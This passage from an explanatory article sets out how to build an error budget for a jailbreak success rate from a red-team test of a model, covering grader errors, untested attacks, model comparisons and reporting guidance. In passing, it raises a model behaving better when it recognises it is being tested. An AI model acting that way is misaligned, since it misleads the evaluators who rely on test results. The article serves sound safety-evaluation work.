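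The 2 points for run-wide shifts apply to the corrected rate. If they applied to the measured rate instead, the correction would increase them to 2.5 points, and the margin would be 8.6 points.

The goals are the largest source of random error. The company knows the true positive rate less precisely than any other input, but this imprecision hardly affects the estimate, because only about 9% of the responses are real successes that the grader could miss, while the false positive rate applies to the other 91%.

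The corrected rate has a 95% interval from 0.6% to 16.9%. An ordinary interval around the measured 12%, ignoring families and grading mistakes, would run from 8.3% to 15.7%, less than half as wide. A symmetric margin is only approximate this close to zero, so a simulation would give a better interval.

### Errors to show as ranges

The 8.75% describes only the attacks that the company tested. Suppose these make up 70% of real attempts and nobody knows how often the other 30% succeed. Then

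rate over all real attempts = 0.7 × 8.75% + 0.3 × success rate of the untested attacks

The rate is about 6% if the untested attacks never work and about 36% if they always work. Adding the random error at each end widens the range to 0.4% to 42%.

The upper limit depends on knowing the 70%. Kaur shows why with an extreme case, in which all the harm comes from a kind of input that makes up nearly all real use but that the test almost never draws. A test with no harmful responses would provide no information about the rate in use. If the company had no idea what share of real attempts its attacks represented, the range would extend to 100%. If it had estimated the 70% from 200 attempts drawn at random from its logs, the true share could plausibly be between 64% and 76%, so the range could be 24 to 36 points wide.

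An error can go into the variance total if it would average out over repeats of the test and the testers have data on its size. Errors from choosing goals and labeling responses would average out to some extent, because another team would choose different goals and label different responses, and its mistakes would partly cancel the company's. Missing attacks don't average out, because every repeat with the same list of attacks misses the same ones. Errors also persist across repeats when goals don't resemble real requests, test prompts are in the training data, or the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Without data on the size of these persistent errors, the company can only show a range for each.

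Measurement scientists often turn a range into a standard deviation by assuming that every value in it is equally likely, which makes the standard deviation half the width divided by √3. Here that is 15/√3, or 8.7 points, and the company would report a rate of 21% with a margin of 18 points. The assumption does little harm for a thermometer that the manufacturer guarantees to within half a degree, but for the company it implies that the untested attacks probably succeed about half the time, and the company has no evidence for that.

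Ranges also combine differently from random errors. Independent random errors of 3 and 4 points combine to 5 points, because they are rarely both extreme in the same direction. But two ranges can both be at their worst ends, so their limits add. If the tested attacks might also succeed up to 6 points more often in real use, because the model recognizes some tests, the upper end of the range rises from 36% to about 40% (0.7 × 14.75% + 30%), while the lower end stays at 6%.

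The company can narrow a range by making an assumption, as long as it states the assumption. If it assumes that the untested attacks succeed no more than half the time, the range becomes 6% to 21%. Readers who find this too optimistic can use the wider range.

Some differences between rates come from choices, not errors, so they shouldn't go into either calculation. A one-attempt rate and a within-10-attempts rate measure different things, as do rates that weight fraud and malware differently. The company should publish these as separate rates, each with its own error budget.

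### What the next dollar should buy

The largest error in the budget is not always the best one to spend money on, because some errors cost much less to reduce than others. Suppose writing and checking a new goal costs $20, an expert label $5, and an automatically graded attempt 10 cents. Suppose also that half the variance of a single verdict comes from differences between attempts on the same goal.

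| Purchase | Approximate cost | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 8.1 points |
| 50 goals in ten new families | $1,000 | 7.8 points |
| 200 more expert labels on random responses | $1,000 | 7.8 points |
| A second attempt at every goal in the same run | $30 | 7.8 points |
| A complete rerun on another day | $30 | 7.3 points |
| Nine reruns on nine other days | $270 | 6.5 points |

At these prices, reruns on other days are by far the best use of money, although the goals are the largest source of error. A rerun on another day reduces both the randomness of the responses and the run-wide shifts, while a second attempt in the same run reduces only the randomness. But reruns soon stop helping because they use the same goals and labels, and no number of them would bring the margin below 6.3 points.

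After ten runs in total, the company could lower the margin to 6.1 points by spending another $1,000 on labels, or to 6.2 points by spending it on goals. If goals cost $5 each instead of $20, the same money would buy 200 of them and lower the margin to 5.6 points.

Better planning can also reduce the margin with almost no extra work. If the company had tested half of the families on one day and half on another, the run-wide shifts would have partly cancelled out, and the margin would have been 7.6 points instead of 8.1. Adding goals reduces the margin more when they form new families. Sixty new families of five goals each would lower it to 6.8 points, while adding 300 goals to the existing families would lower it only to 7.6.

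The choice between testing new goals and repeating old ones depends on how much of the variance is between goals and how much is within them, which testers can estimate with a statistical model. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that estimates each question's difficulty and divides the variance between and within questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes their work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On questions about tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from one question to another. On questions about logical fallacies, the pattern was reversed. Repeats would therefore help more on the fallacies, and new questions would help more on the tables. Two kinds of harmful request with equal jailbreak rates could differ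 in the same way.

Testers can also use early results to decide where to make the remaining attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) presents its program for doing this in *Optimal stopping*. The program keeps sampling where results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise enough or no longer changing. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes the statistical method behind it.

The program cut the planned runs on public benchmarks by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores, although none of the benchmarks named were jailbreak tests. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the test is meant to find. That safeguard would matter for well-defended models. But the program tracks only random error, so it would also stop testing when its estimate was precise but wrong.

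None of these purchases narrows the 30-point range from the untested attacks, and neither would removing every other error in the budget. If the company wants the average rate over real attempts, it should pay to test new attacks first. Suppose another $1,000 covers testing attacks that make up half of the untested 30% of real attempts, and they work 20% of the time. The range for all real attempts, not counting random error, then shrinks from 6–36% to 9–24%.

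A company that only wants to know whether a patch stopped the attacks it already tested can ignore coverage and should spend its money on rerunning those attacks and labeling the results.

### Comparing two models

Some of these errors cancel out in a comparison. Suppose the company tests a rival's model on the same 300 goals with the same grader, and the grader counts 60 successes, or 20%. With the same error rates, the rival's corrected rate is 18.75%, 10 points higher than the company's.

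Both models are tested on the same goals, so an unusually easy set raises both rates. If attacks succeeded against both models on 23 of the goals, comparing the results goal by goal cuts the variance from the choice of goals by about 40%. Uncertainty about the grader's error rates almost cancels out of the gap between the two models, as long as those rates are the same for both. If the false positive rate were 6% instead of 5%, for example, both corrected rates would fall by about a point.

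Run-wide shifts cancel out of the gap only if they affect both models. If each model runs on its own provider's service, the shifts may be separate, and then both add to the error in the gap. With independent shifts of 2 points for each model, the 95% margin for the gap is 9.5 points, so the interval runs from 0.5 to 19.5 points. Two separate sets of 300 goals would have given a margin of 11.3 points, and the interval would have included zero.

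This all assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both models. If its false positive rate were 14% on the rival's model instead of 5%, the rival's corrected rate would be about 8.5%, and grading error would explain the whole gap. A 9-point difference is plausible. Chouldechova and colleagues constructed an example in which the false positive rates differ by 14 points, and two equally unsafe models score 46% and 60%. Adding goals or reruns would only make the company more confident in the false gap.

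If the company has labels only for its own model, it should show this error as a range. For example, if it believes the false positive rate on the rival's model is between 0% and 10%, the gap is between 5 and 15 points before accounting for random error.

Labeling 300 responses from the rival's model would replace that range with a variance. If the error rates were the same as before, the estimated gap would still be 10 points, but the margin would rise from 9.5 to 10.6 because the two sets of labels have separate sampling errors. The interval would then include zero. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, since the narrower one relied on an untested assumption.

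Untested attacks can also change the comparison. If they make up 30% of real attempts, and could all succeed against one model and all fail against the other, the overall gap could be anywhere from −23 to 37 points. If the company had reason to think that the success rate of these attacks differed by no more than 10 points between the models, the overall gap would be between 4 and 10 points, and the ranking would hold unless random error changed it.

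### Reporting templates and official guidance

A reader can build such a budget only if the developer publishes the inputs. Kaur's 22-field template covers many of them, with one form for each model and category of harm. For the company's test, the form would list 300 trials, 36 harmful responses, one response per prompt, a ρ of 0.2 and an exact 95% interval of about 8.5% to 16.2%.

Kaur warns against calculating this exact interval from the equivalent number of unrelated goals, because the exact method requires a whole number of independent trials. The template instead calls for the exact interval from the actual counts and a second interval from a model that accounts for clustering. Neither interval corrects for grading mistakes, so both would be centered near 12% instead of 8.75%.

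Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations, mainly about bias. Testers should define precisely what they are measuring, and make sure the quantities they compare are comparable. They should check that complying with each prompt would count as harmful. They should also report the grader's accuracy for each model and attack, and correct the jailbreak rates where that accuracy differs.

| Input to the budget | Kaur's template | Chouldechova and colleagues' recommendations |
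|---|---|---|
| Definition of the rate | Category of harm, threat model and unit of trial | Full threat model, including how attempts count toward a goal |
| Counts | Trials, harmful responses and responses per prompt | Not specified |
| Clustering | ρ and an adjusted interval | Not specified |
| Grader's error rates | No field | For each model and attack |
| Run-wide shifts | No field | Not specified |
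| Untested attacks | Success rate on attack families held back from the main test | Threat model states the attacker's conditions |

The two proposals complement each other, and a developer could follow both. Neither requires repeated runs on different days, which reduced the error with the least effort in the invented case.

Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that testers often can't fix these problems afterwards without very detailed records. The researchers had to run their own experiments because reanalyzing existing logs wasn't enough. A developer should therefore save every response along with its goal, family, attack, date and grade, even if it publishes only totals.

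Official guidance has concentrated on other kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026, with voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST said it expected to write guidelines for further types of evaluation. In November it requested comments on another draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with a model's help, so studies of it measure what happens after a model gives an answer, which a jailbreak rate doesn't cover.

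In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies to which the UK and the US belong, published its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do, and explicitly excludes the interpretation of results and red teaming, including automated tests of refusals. Two of its recommendations would still improve a jailbreak test. Evaluators should check an automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample, and weigh statistical power against cost when they choose how many items and trials to use.

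AISI has worked on safeguards more directly. It proposed principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in February 2025 and published a statistical framework for assessing automated graders later that year. But neither AISI nor NIST seems to have issued a standard form for reporting the errors in a jailbreak rate.

### False precision, cost and the worst case

A table of standard deviations can make guesses look like measurements. The best protection is to recalculate the total with different guesses. If ρ in the company's test were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the margin would be 7.6 points, and if it were 0.4, the margin would be 9.1, so a rough value of ρ is enough. The false positive rate matters much more, because a true value of 8% instead of 5% would lower the corrected rate from 8.75% to 5.2%. The company should also round the result and report "about 9%, give or take 8 points", because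 a bare 12% suggests too much precision.

A budget is still misleading if it leaves out an important source of error, since readers may take the total as complete. The company can reduce this risk by listing the sources it couldn't measure, with a range or at least a note for each, but the list will miss any source that nobody has thought of.

The cost of an error budget depends on the cost of each attempt. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of AI agents, or $1.84 per run. A typical jailbreak attempt is much shorter than an agent's task. Even at $1.84 per attempt, rerunning the company's test would cost about $550, less than the $1,500 it would pay for its 300 expert labels. Small teams could label fewer responses and accept a wider margin of error. But if each trial is a campaign by skilled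 people that takes several days, a team may be unable to afford to repeat it and will then have to guess the run-wide line.

The most serious objection to this budget is that it concerns an average, while a determined attacker needs only one attack that works. The average could be 8.75% even if an untested attack always succeeds, and more work on the budget's other lines would not reveal that attack.

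The company can report the success rate of its strongest attack separately, but that figure needs its own error budget. Missing attacks make it too low, and chance tends to make it too high because the attack that scores best is often one that was lucky. If ten attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and the company tries each on a separate set of 30 goals, the best of the ten will score about 19% on average. Running that attack again on new goals removes this bias. The upper limit for the worst case stays at 100%, and the company can only supplement it with evidence on how much effort skilled attackers put in before they succeeded or gave up.
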